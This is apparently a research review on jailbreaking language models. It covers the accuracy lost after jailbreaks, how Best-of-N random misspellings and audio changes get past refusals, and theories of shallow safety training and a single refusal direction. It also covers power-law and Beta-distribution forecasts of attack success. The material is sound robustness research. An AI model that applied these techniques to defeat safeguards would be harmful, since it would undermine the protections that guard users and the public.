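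The questions covered mathematics and biology. Nikolić and colleagues instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse one of these subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to sound dangerous, so that the model's own safety training led it to refuse. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange wording alone didn't spoil the answers. They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured what share of the model's original accuracy was lost:

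$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so failing often does not in itself raise a jailbreak's tax.

The tax, meaning the share of accuracy lost after a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B solved 94% of a set of school maths problems before it was jailbroken. After a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. A jailbreak that fills the prompt with example conversations reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

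Reversing the refusal training restored nearly all of the accuracy, so the training did not cause the loss. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and harder maths problems did not consistently lead to a greater loss.

Nikolić and colleagues did not test Best-of-N perturbations. These might carry a smaller jailbreak tax, since shuffling letters leaves the question's content in place, while rewriting a request can lose or distort details. But a model may also misread scrambled text.

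### What the requests stand for

A success rate also depends on what the testers asked for. Many requests in public test sets ask for facts that are easy to find. In a small check for HarmBench, one author spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several sets. The author found answers to half of the requests from AdvBench, an older set that Nguyen and colleagues used, and to none of HarmBench's requests with background information. The standard requests in the Best-of-N test are modelled partly on AdvBench, so many of them may be just as easy to search for, though nobody seems to have checked.

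Souly and colleagues deliberately chose easy questions. Someone with internet access could write a good answer to any of the 313 within an hour. This makes responses easier to grade and lets researchers publish them without spreading dangerous knowledge. The choice is sensible for measuring refusals, because a model that declines a request should do so whether or not the answer is online. But a successful jailbreak on such a request may give the user little that a search engine wouldn't.

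The Best-of-N test used only standard requests. Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher success rates on requests with background information, so including those might have raised the test's success rates.

The mix of topics also matters because an attack success rate gives every request the same weight, so an insulting message counts as much as help with a weapon. Some sets also repeat requests, so one weakness can count many times. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for essentially the same instructions. HarmBench aims to exclude requests that people might make for good reasons. This makes the grading clearer but leaves out many of the borderline cases where Larsen found models to be least consistent.

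Most of these tests consist of one message and one reply, whereas someone working on a real project would ask follow-up questions and combine many answers. If a task needs ten answers and each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. But follow-up questions also let people find and fix mistakes, so a single-reply test could overstate or understate how much help they would get. Nikolić and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of multi-step tasks. It found that jailbroken models lost little of their ability, although it tested only one jailbreak method.

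## Why small changes and retries defeat refusals

Each attempt in the Best-of-N test combines a new perturbation with a new random reply, and either could turn a refusal into an answer. Hughes and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by holding one fixed while varying the other. For example, one could send the unchanged question 500 times, or send many different misspellings of it to a model that always picks its most likely next word.

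### Changed inputs and random outputs

Hughes and colleagues sent each of the 159 requests 500 times with the wording unchanged, at temperature 1. Based on the ratios they report, this succeeded on about 7% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 19% for GPT-4o and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 500 perturbed attempts, the rates were 23%, 66% and 57%. Perturbation therefore multiplied the success rate by about 3.5 on Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and by about 22 on Sonnet.

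These figures assume that the December 2024 paper swapped the names Sonnet and GPT-4o in its text. The text gives 68% for Sonnet and 56% for GPT-4o, but the paper's cost table gives 57% for Sonnet and 66% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o has the higher rate at every other budget in that table. The text also gives Sonnet a 56% success rate for images after 500 attempts, which can't be right because Sonnet's rate after 7,200 attempts was 33%.

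The perturbed rates are also bootstrap estimates, which are too high at small budgets. The slope of the curves suggests they are eight to eleven percentage points too high here. Correcting for this would make perturbation only about twice as effective as plain repetition on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but still nearly 20 times as effective on Sonnet. The Sonnet ratio is imprecise because plain repetition worked on only about four requests.

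Repetition alone works much better on some models, such as the Llama 2-7B that Nguyen and colleagues tested, though they used different requests and a different grader.

Hughes and colleagues reran the full text test with perturbations at temperature 0 to limit the randomness of the output. The attack success rate on Claude 3 Opus fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about one request, so changes to the input were enough to produce nearly all the successes. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell by 27.7 points, from 50% to 22%, so more than half of the successes disappeared without the extra randomness. The drops for the other models were between these two.

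Repeating an unperturbed prompt 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate. The rate stayed flat for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose replies evidently still varied. Hughes and colleagues think this randomness contributed little compared with the perturbations.

A smaller experiment with speech supports the same conclusion. When the program applied the same audio changes on every attempt, the success rate still rose with the number of attempts, but much more slowly than when the changes varied.

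### Sending a successful prompt again

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful perturbed prompt another 100 times and recorded how often it drew a harmful response. A prompt that reliably gets past the safety training should work again when it is resent.

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 52% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% | 50% | 23% |
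| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 29% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 28% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 15% | 29% |

The text results average 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. The paper's own averages are inconsistent. It gives 30% for temperature 1 in one place, and 32% and 47% for the two temperatures in another, so the figures for individual models are safer to cite.

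Best-of-N stops at the first harmful response, so it often stops on a prompt that succeeded by chance. When sent again at temperature 1, successful text prompts failed more often than they worked, on average, on each of the six models. Successful speech recordings for Gemini 1.5 Flash worked again 15% of the time on average, but the median was about 2%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness and does not discover reliable patterns.

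The particular wording still matters, however. Suppose that p_a is the chance that misspelling *a* gets the lemon cake recipe. A misspelling with twice the chance is twice as likely to supply the first success, so the expected success rate when the tester sends the successful misspelling again is

$$\frac{\text{average of }p_a^2}{\text{average of }p_a}$$

If every misspelling of a prompt has a 0.5% chance of getting past the model's refusal, one that succeeds will work again 0.5% of the time. If instead one misspelling in 100 has a 50% chance and the rest have none, the average chance is still 0.5%, so the first success takes about as long to arrive. But the misspelling that succeeded will work again half the time.

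Sonnet's results look more like the second case. Of the 124 requests it eventually answered, only about 53 succeeded within 50 attempts. Even if every perturbation of those 53 had worked every time, and the rest had the low success rates implied by their longer runs, successful prompts would have worked again only about 44% of the time. The actual figure was 46%, so some perturbed wordings must have been far more effective than others. Both the program's choice of wording and the model's reply are partly random.

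### The search for a pattern

To test whether successful wordings have something in common, Hughes and colleagues showed the models separate lists of perturbed text prompts that had succeeded and failed against them, and asked for a description of each list. The descriptions revealed no meaningful difference between the successful and failed prompts.

Speech allowed a closer analysis because the program could record each change as a number, such as how much it raised the pitch. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 combinations of audio changes to every request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of the requests for either Gemini model. They also sorted the successful combinations into groups and found no relationship between these groups and the topics of the requests. Hacking requests, for instance, did not need a particular kind of distortion.

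Successful recordings were also unreliable, working again on Gemini 1.5 Flash only 14.6% of the time. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" cut this rate to 2.5%, and speeding up the speech slightly cut the original rate about tenfold. Regenerating a recording so that it sounded identical, with tiny differences in the sound wave, lowered the rate to 9.7%.

The audio changes themselves weakly predicted success. Hughes and colleagues trained statistical models to predict success on 1,804 recordings, half of them successful. The best model used only the audio changes, not the request, and ranked a random success above a random failure 68% of the time (an AUC of 0.68), compared with 50% for guessing. Successful combinations of changes also tended to cluster, which they attribute to the attacked models being more vulnerable to unfamiliar audio.

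### Why the same requests are hard for different models

The perturbations that worked had little in common, but the same requests were often hard to jailbreak on different models (rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8). Difficulty varied gradually across requests, with about as many needing 10 to 100 attempts as needing 100 to 1,000.

Developers may train their models to refuse similar requests, and to refuse some more firmly than others. If the lemon cake recipe is the bakery's most famous secret, its assistant was probably trained on more examples of refusing to reveal it than of refusing to reveal the plum cake recipe. A rival bakery may have trained its assistant in much the same way.

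The grader, GPT-4o, could also produce some of the correlation. If it tended to miss harmful answers to a particular request, that request would look difficult on every model, and the human reviewers would not have noticed because they read only flagged responses. But the grader can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also graded a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, and that model's correlations with the others were only 0.3 to 0.5. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce harmful content. Hughes and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that circuit breaking gives a different kind of protection.

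### Safety training that covers too few kinds of input

*Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, offers two explanations for jailbreaks, both summarised in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). One is that a model's training to be helpful competes with its training to be safe, so a strong appeal to helpfulness can get the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. This fits the case of a customer who claims to need the lemon cake recipe for a school project, but it does not fit Best-of-N well, because scrambled letters add no reason to comply.

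The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, fits better. A model learns to read from an enormous amount of text, including some full of typing errors, but its safety training uses far fewer examples. It may therefore understand a badly misspelled request without having learned to refuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem and gives the example of safeguards that fail when someone writes in a language uncommon in the model's training data.

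Mismatched generalisation would explain why perturbations worked so much better than repeating the same prompt on Sonnet. It may also explain why, in the speech tests, a single change, such as a different accent or some background noise, raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points, while random combinations of changes eventually succeeded on most requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that ordinary audio changes are well covered in training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* similarly argues that a model may resist several jailbreak techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination is too far from its training examples.

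Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that unfamiliar wording simply escapes the safety training. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the statistically clear effects of rewording made models safer, whereas this idea predicts that rewording should usually make them less safe. However, their paraphrases and translations were much tidier than scrambled text. The translation test by Nguyen and colleagues showed that the evidence from uncommon languages also depends heavily on the grader.

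Mismatched generalisation also does little to explain why the same misspelled prompt works on one attempt and fails on the next. The explanation has to include how the model produces its reply.

### Refusals decided in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues) argues that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In the paper's tests on 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2-7B began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

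Forcing a version of Llama 2-7B with no safety training to begin its replies with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model trained only to predict text will usually continue a refusal with more refusal, because refusals continue that way in ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making the model likely to open with a refusal phrase.

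To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues had the trained and untrained versions read the same harmful answers, and compared their predictions for each next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_{t}P_{\text{trained}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(t)}{P_{\text{untrained}}(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token *t*. D is zero if the two versions give every token the same probability. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have. When Qi and colleagues supplied progressively longer openings of harmful answers, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50%.

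They trace this to training. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

This would explain why plain repetition sometimes works, because the model occasionally draws an opening other than a refusal and carries on from there. It also fits the resending experiment, where successful prompts at temperature 0 tended to work either nearly every time or almost never. Suppose a misspelling gives the bakery's assistant a 60% chance of starting with "Here is the recipe" and a 40% chance of starting with "I'm sorry". At temperature 1, the misspelling works 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 it works every time because the assistant always picks the likelier opening.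 If the probabilities were reversed, it would never work at temperature 0.

Qi and colleagues also tested the idea by training a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. The training changed the model's predictions deeper into the reply and made it more resistant to jailbreaks that rely on random sampling. This is stronger evidence than the divergence alone, which shows only where the two versions differ.

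Later papers accept the basic finding. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) says the first few tokens are decisive for the safety of the whole response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the safety training of current models shallow, but shows that the decision to answer or refuse can come later. It trains a model to assess the request before writing a token that commits it to answering or refusing. The effect of training is spread over the assessment and peaks near that token. Overwriting the token could make the reply safer or less safe, so the reply's safety still depended heavily on a single decision.

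Reasoning models also begin their answers late, yet repeated attempts still jailbroke o1-mini on most requests, so a later decision is evidently not enough by itself. A theory about openings also doesn't explain why scrambling a question makes a different opening more likely. To explain that, researchers have looked at what happens inside the model as it processes the question.

### A direction for refusal

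As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over a set of harmful requests and again over a set of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}=\text{average activations}_{\text{harmful}}-\text{average activations}_{\text{harmless}}$$

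The result, **r**, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

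If refusal depends on how far the activations point in one direction, a few scrambled letters might shift them just enough to make a refusal and an answer about equally likely. The reply would then depend on chance. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an algorithm designs to defeat refusals, suppressed the refusal direction as the model processed the prompt. But a random misspelling may not act in the same way.

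The same mechanism would explain why Zhou and colleagues found that rewording made models refuse some harmless requests, since a random change can push the activations either way. It might also explain why some requests resist jailbreaking on every model, if those requests produce an especially strong refusal signal. *Escaping Alignment* builds its mathematical model of Best-of-N on a related assumption, that a single boundary separates safe from unsafe text.

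A single direction probably did not fully explain refusals, even in the original models. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 70B, the model answered 63% of HarmBench's 159 standard requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). It answered only 4% with its usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, so something other than the removed direction could apparently still produce refusals.

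*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and those for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest. But strengthening or weakening refusal along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a shared core of internal features, with additional features for each category that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

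*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two other corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

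Zhao and colleagues' distinction matters for Best-of-N because a misspelled request could succeed in two ways. The model might not recognise it as harmful, as mismatched generalisation would suggest, or it might recognise the harm and still begin an answer. Measuring both signals on the same perturbed prompts could show which happens more often. Researchers can do this on open models, but outsiders can't see the activations of commercial models like those in the original test.

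## How success grows with the number of attempts

Without knowing what happens inside a model, a tester can describe how often a jailbreak succeeds with one number per request, the probability p that a single attempt works. If p stays constant throughout a test and attempts are independent, p alone determines the chance of at least one success in any given number of attempts.

### One request

Suppose every attempt to get the lemon cake recipe succeeds with probability p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The customer gets the recipe unless all N attempts fail, so

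$$P(\text{success within }N)=1-(1-p)^N$$

While N is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of at least one success is close to N times p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it. When N equals 1/p, the chance is about 63%, and with three times as many attempts it is about 95%. If p is one in 1,000, for example, 100 attempts will probably all fail, but at least one of 3,000 will probably succeed.

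After N failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N, because if p were 3/N, the formula gives only about a 5% chance of that many failures. If a model refuses 10,000 times in a row, for example, this bound is about 0.03%, so the tester still can't conclude that p is zero.

### A set of requests

For a set of K requests, the expected ASR@N is the average of this formula over the requests:

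$$\text{ASR@}N=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

Suppose the bakery has three secret recipes, and the assistant guards some much better than others. The values of p here are invented.

| Recipe | p | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon cake | 0.1 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Ginger cake | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Plum cake | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
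| Mean (ASR@N) | | 3.4% | 36.5% | 69.8% |

Nearly all of the increase in the mean comes from the lemon cake recipe between one and 100 attempts, and from the ginger cake recipe between 100 and 10,000. The mean rises slowly and steadily, although each recipe goes from almost safe to almost certainly revealed over a fairly small range in the number of attempts.

The average p does not predict this curve well. If all three recipes had a p of 3.4%, ASR@1 would be the same as in the table, but ASR@100 would be about 97% instead of 36.5%. To predict how success grows, a tester needs to know how p varies across requests, especially how many have a very small p.

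### The power law in the Best-of-N results

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their Best-of-N curves well:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}$$

The left side is zero when the success rate is 100%, so the formula describes how quickly the rate approaches 100%. The formula is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, so it appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The constant b sets the line's slope and a sets its height. Many of the models had similar values of b but very different values of a.

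For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published attack success rates (ASR) on text, 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, imply an exponent b of about 0.28. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) by nearly half.

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether a short run could predict a long one by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to the full budget. The predictions missed the final success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). The forecasts were accurate for models with low final rates, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models with high rates.

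Part of the shortfall may come from the bootstrap's bias at small N. This bias makes the curve look flatter than it is, so a line through it ends too low. Hughes and colleagues tried a modified bootstrap to reduce the problem.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" suggests that the method may eventually get an answer to any request, but notes that this needs testing at much larger N. The formula can't settle this, because it approaches 100% for any positive a and b. If a tenth of the requests had no chance of success on any attempt, the true curve would level off at 90%, and a run with few attempts might not reveal the plateau.

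### How exponential curves average to a power law

For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. This exponential decay is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how averaging over requests that each follow an exponential curve could produce a power law.

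After many attempts, the average failure rate depends mainly on requests with a very small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After N attempts, the model has probably answered most requests with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it. The share still unanswered is therefore close to the share with p below 1/N. If that share falls as a power of N, so does the average failure rate.

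Suppose that for a tenth of a bakery chain's secret recipes, the chance p that a single attempt reveals the recipe is below 1 in 100. For a hundredth of them, p is below 1 in 10,000, and the pattern continues for smaller values of p. About 9% of the recipes will still be secret after 100 attempts on each, and about 0.9% after 10,000. Making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the number still secret only tenfold, because the remaining recipes tend to be the hardest to extract.

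Schaeffer and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the density of requests near p = 0 is approximately C times p to the power b − 1, then for large N

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only contributes a constant. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this particular pile-up of requests near zero.

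The estimated values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, had roughly the predicted pattern near zero in both the Best-of-N data and data from small language models that attempted 128 maths problems many times. The maths data are probably the better test, because a Best-of-N run provides at most one success per request from which to estimate p.

Llama 3 8B was the exception, with the attack's failure rate falling faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so no very resistant requests remained to slow the fall in the average failure rate. Hughes and colleagues report a final attack success rate of 94% for their unprotected Llama model, after people rejected some of the successes the grader had counted. "Every request" therefore probably refers to the grader's original verdicts, and the exception might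 be less clear with the corrected labels.

### Forecasts from a Beta distribution

If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread first and calculate the curve from it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this over fitting a straight line to the early success rates. Ordinary line-fitting ignores that these rates all come from the same responses, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others.

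Extrapolating from the early part of a curve can also overestimate later growth. If a test set has many moderately difficult requests and a few extremely difficult ones, the success rate might rise quickly over the first hundred attempts as the model answers the moderate requests, then soon slow down because mostly the extremely difficult ones remain.

Kazdan and colleagues and, a few months later, Feng and colleagues both describe the spread of p with a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with density proportional to

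$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The smaller α is, the more requests have a p close to zero. The tester sends each request n times, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. A request with no successes is evidence that its p is small, but the method doesn't treat its p as zero.

With a Beta distribution, the average failure rate at large N is approximately a constant times N to the power −α, so the model also produces a power law. Feng and colleagues remove the constant by comparing the failure rate at N with the rate the tester has already measured at n:

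$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the measured success rate is 60% at n = 100, and α is 0.3. At N = 10,000, (n/N)^α is 0.01^0.3, or about 0.25. The share of requests still unanswered therefore falls from 40% to about 10%, which gives a forecast success rate of about 90%.

If α were 0.1, the forecast would be 75%, and if α were 0.6, it would be over 97%, so a small α means slow growth. The paper states in one passage that risk rises rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts its own formula.

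Feng and colleagues tested the rule with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about six at worst. A simpler method's predictions were off by 12.04 points on average.

The simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its p in the formula for a single request. If 100 attempts fail to extract the plum cake recipe, this method sets that request's p to zero and predicts that no later attempt will succeed. It therefore tends to underestimate later success. For perturbed text on GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one grader, it predicted a success rate of 77%, while the Beta rule predicted 89% and the actual rate was 93%.

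The Beta rule also worked fairly well with fewer requests. Its average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

Rearranging the rule gives an estimate of how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate, which is another way to express a model's robustness. In three examples, Feng and colleagues estimated the number of attempts needed to reach 95% to within 4%, 12% and 19% of the actual numbers.

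These results support forecasts over a tenfold increase in attempts, but the 60% example above covers a hundredfold increase. A tester also can't reuse the fitted values of α and β after changing the model, attack, request set or grader. Because the forecasts predict the same grader's later verdicts, they include any responses it wrongly marks as successful jailbreaks.

### Rankings that change with the budget

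An attack or a model that looks worst after one attempt may not look worst after 100. Suppose each attempt on one bakery's assistant has a 1% chance of success for every recipe, while each attempt on a rival's assistant has a 10% chance for half its recipes and no chance for the rest. With one attempt per recipe, the expected success rate is 1% for the first bakery and 5% for the rival. With 100 attempts per recipe, the rates are 63% and 50%, respectively, and with 1,000 they are nearly 100% and 50%.

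Feng and colleagues found that which of two attacks worked better on GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts per request. With one attempt, random text perturbations succeeded less often than an attack in which a trained model writes text to add to the request. By 15 attempts, the perturbations succeeded more often. At 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model's attack.

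Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, and found that their ranking reversed when both were allowed up to five responses per request. Originally, repeatedly rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, and a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one response each. With up to five responses each, the scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also reduced the starting versions of each request used in rewriting from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

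For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates across a range of attempt counts. A curve can show that one model is safer against a casual user and another against a persistent one, which a single success rate cannot.

### What a short test can't determine

The forecasts so far depend on assumptions about requests that rarely or never succeeded during the test. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that this dependence is generally unavoidable. If a tester makes n attempts per request, the pattern of successes determines the average success rate for any number of attempts up to n. Beyond n, two different distributions of p can produce exactly the same pattern but different success rates. Testing more requests without increasing n doesn't solve this problem.

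In a test with 16 attempts per attack recipe, a recipe that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in a million will both almost certainly fail every time. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63% for the first recipe and 1% for the second.

A tester who knows only the 60% success rate from the earlier example faces the same ambiguity. The other 40% of requests may have a p of zero, in which case the rate will never rise. Or every request may have a p of about 0.9%, in which case nearly all will have succeeded by N = 1,000. The number of successes per request can help distinguish these cases, but the 90% forecast still depends on how well the Beta distribution describes the hardest requests.

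Singh and Singh measured the uncertainty using public data with 10,000 attempts per maths or coding problem. They calculated what a tester could have inferred from only 16 attempts. In four cases, the highest failure rate at N = 1,000 consistent with those attempts ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. Because these ratios compare failure rates, they can be large even when every plausible success rate is close to 100%.

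With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to about 3% in two of the cases and almost vanished in another. In that last case, all but one of the 127 problems had an estimated p above 0.2, and the exception had a p of about 0.001. The Beta forecast still understated the remaining failure rate there by a factor of at least 85, according to one of the paper's two ways of estimating the true value, because a smooth curve fitted to many easy problems gave too little weight to a single hard one.

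None of these data came from jailbreak tests, so the numbers don't apply to jailbreaks. But the theorem applies to any test with repeated independent attempts, and jailbreak test sets may well contain a few requests that are much harder than the rest.

### The barrier model

*Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026, disputes the power law itself. It treats a refusal as a barrier that a response has to cross, by analogy with a particle escaping from a trap. For one perturbed version of a request, the chance of a harmful response is

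$$p=e^{-(A+h/T)}$$

with an upper limit of 1. Here A is the part of the barrier that belongs to the request, h is a random part that depends on the perturbation, and T is the temperature. If A is 2 and T is 1, a misspelling with an h of 3 works 0.7% of the time, and a luckier one with an h of 0.5 works about 8% of the time.

Averaging over perturbations gives each request one overall barrier. In this model, the barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests, so fewer requests have an extremely small p than under a Beta distribution. The exponent of the failure rate therefore rises slowly with N, and success grows faster late in a test than a power law fitted to the early part would predict.

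The experiments support this. On Qwen2.5-3B, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to more than 2 at N between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. In a separate test on that model and its 7-billion-parameter version, the barrier model predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 perturbations from data on up to 100. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution.

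On the smaller model, though, the two methods were equally accurate up to about N = 300, and differed in accuracy only once fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unanswered. The choice between them may matter little for many practical forecasts.

A drifting exponent would also help explain two results from Hughes and colleagues. Their curve for GPT-4o bent slightly, with success growing faster than the fitted power law, and their forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. The bias in the bootstrap could have contributed to both results, so they are only weak evidence that the exponent drifts.

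The barrier model may also explain why success grows so gradually with repeated attempts in chat models. Before Qwen2.5-7B's chat training, a typical request in the test had a p of about 49%, and two requests one standard deviation apart in difficulty differed in p by a factor of 1.4. After training, the typical p was about 1.2%, and that factor was about six.

All this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an outsider can't do to a commercial model. A smaller check that altered characters instead had similar results. The main grader was lenient, but the exponent also drifted under a stricter one. It is unknown whether it drifts in the same way on a leading model of 2026.

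### A switch to exponential growth

Another group reported a different departure from the power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled many responses to the same requests, with and without adversarial text written by an algorithm. Without it, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law. With it, the failure rate on weaker models fell much faster at large N, in line with the formula

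$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

The constant μ depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If p stays above some positive minimum for every request, μ is positive and the exponential part eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues conclude that a strong enough attack gives every request such a minimum. Llama 3.2 3B showed this shift from power law to exponential under attack, while a more capable GPT model continued to follow a power law.

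*Escaping Alignment* suggests that the change may come from the size of the request set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the model has answered nearly all the others, the average failure rate follows that request's exponential curve. In the three-recipe example, the assistant has almost certainly given every recipe except the plum cake after 10,000 attempts. From then on the failure rate is one third of 0.99999^N, although the assistant itself hasn't changed.

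*Escaping Alignment* tested this explanation on random subsets of its 400 requests. Each subset followed the barrier model until its hardest request dominated the results, which happened after more attempts in larger subsets. The steep curve that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for Llama 3 8B could have the same cause.

The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between the two explanations. Both predict the contrast that Halder and colleagues found, because adversarial text that raises p for every request also raises it for the hardest one, which would make the small-set effect appear sooner. *Escaping Alignment* tested random noise rather than adversarial text, so its results don't rule out a real minimum under a stronger attack. A good test would be to use the same adversarial text on a larger request set. The change should stay at about the same N if the minimum is real, but move to a larger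 N if the change is a small-set effect.

A grader that wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless responses would also create such a minimum.

### Many users and many different queries

A developer also has to consider millions of users who each ask something different. If query i has probability p_i of drawing a harmful response and users send each of n queries once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

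$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

A few unusually effective queries can account for most of this risk, so Jones and colleagues tried to use a small sample of queries to predict the highest p in a much larger set.

The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, and tested two Claude models from 2024 along with their versions without chat training. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. This let them measure very small probabilities without waiting for a rare success, but it covers only one of the many harmful answers a model might give.

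They then took the ten queries with the highest p in each sample and extended the trend to larger numbers. If p_max(n) is the highest p expected among n queries, the trend is

$$-\log p_{\max}(n)\approx a\,n^{-b}$$

This has the same form as the Best-of-N power law, except that n counts different queries instead of repeated attempts at the same request. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

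With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. Across all the sample sizes tested, the method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

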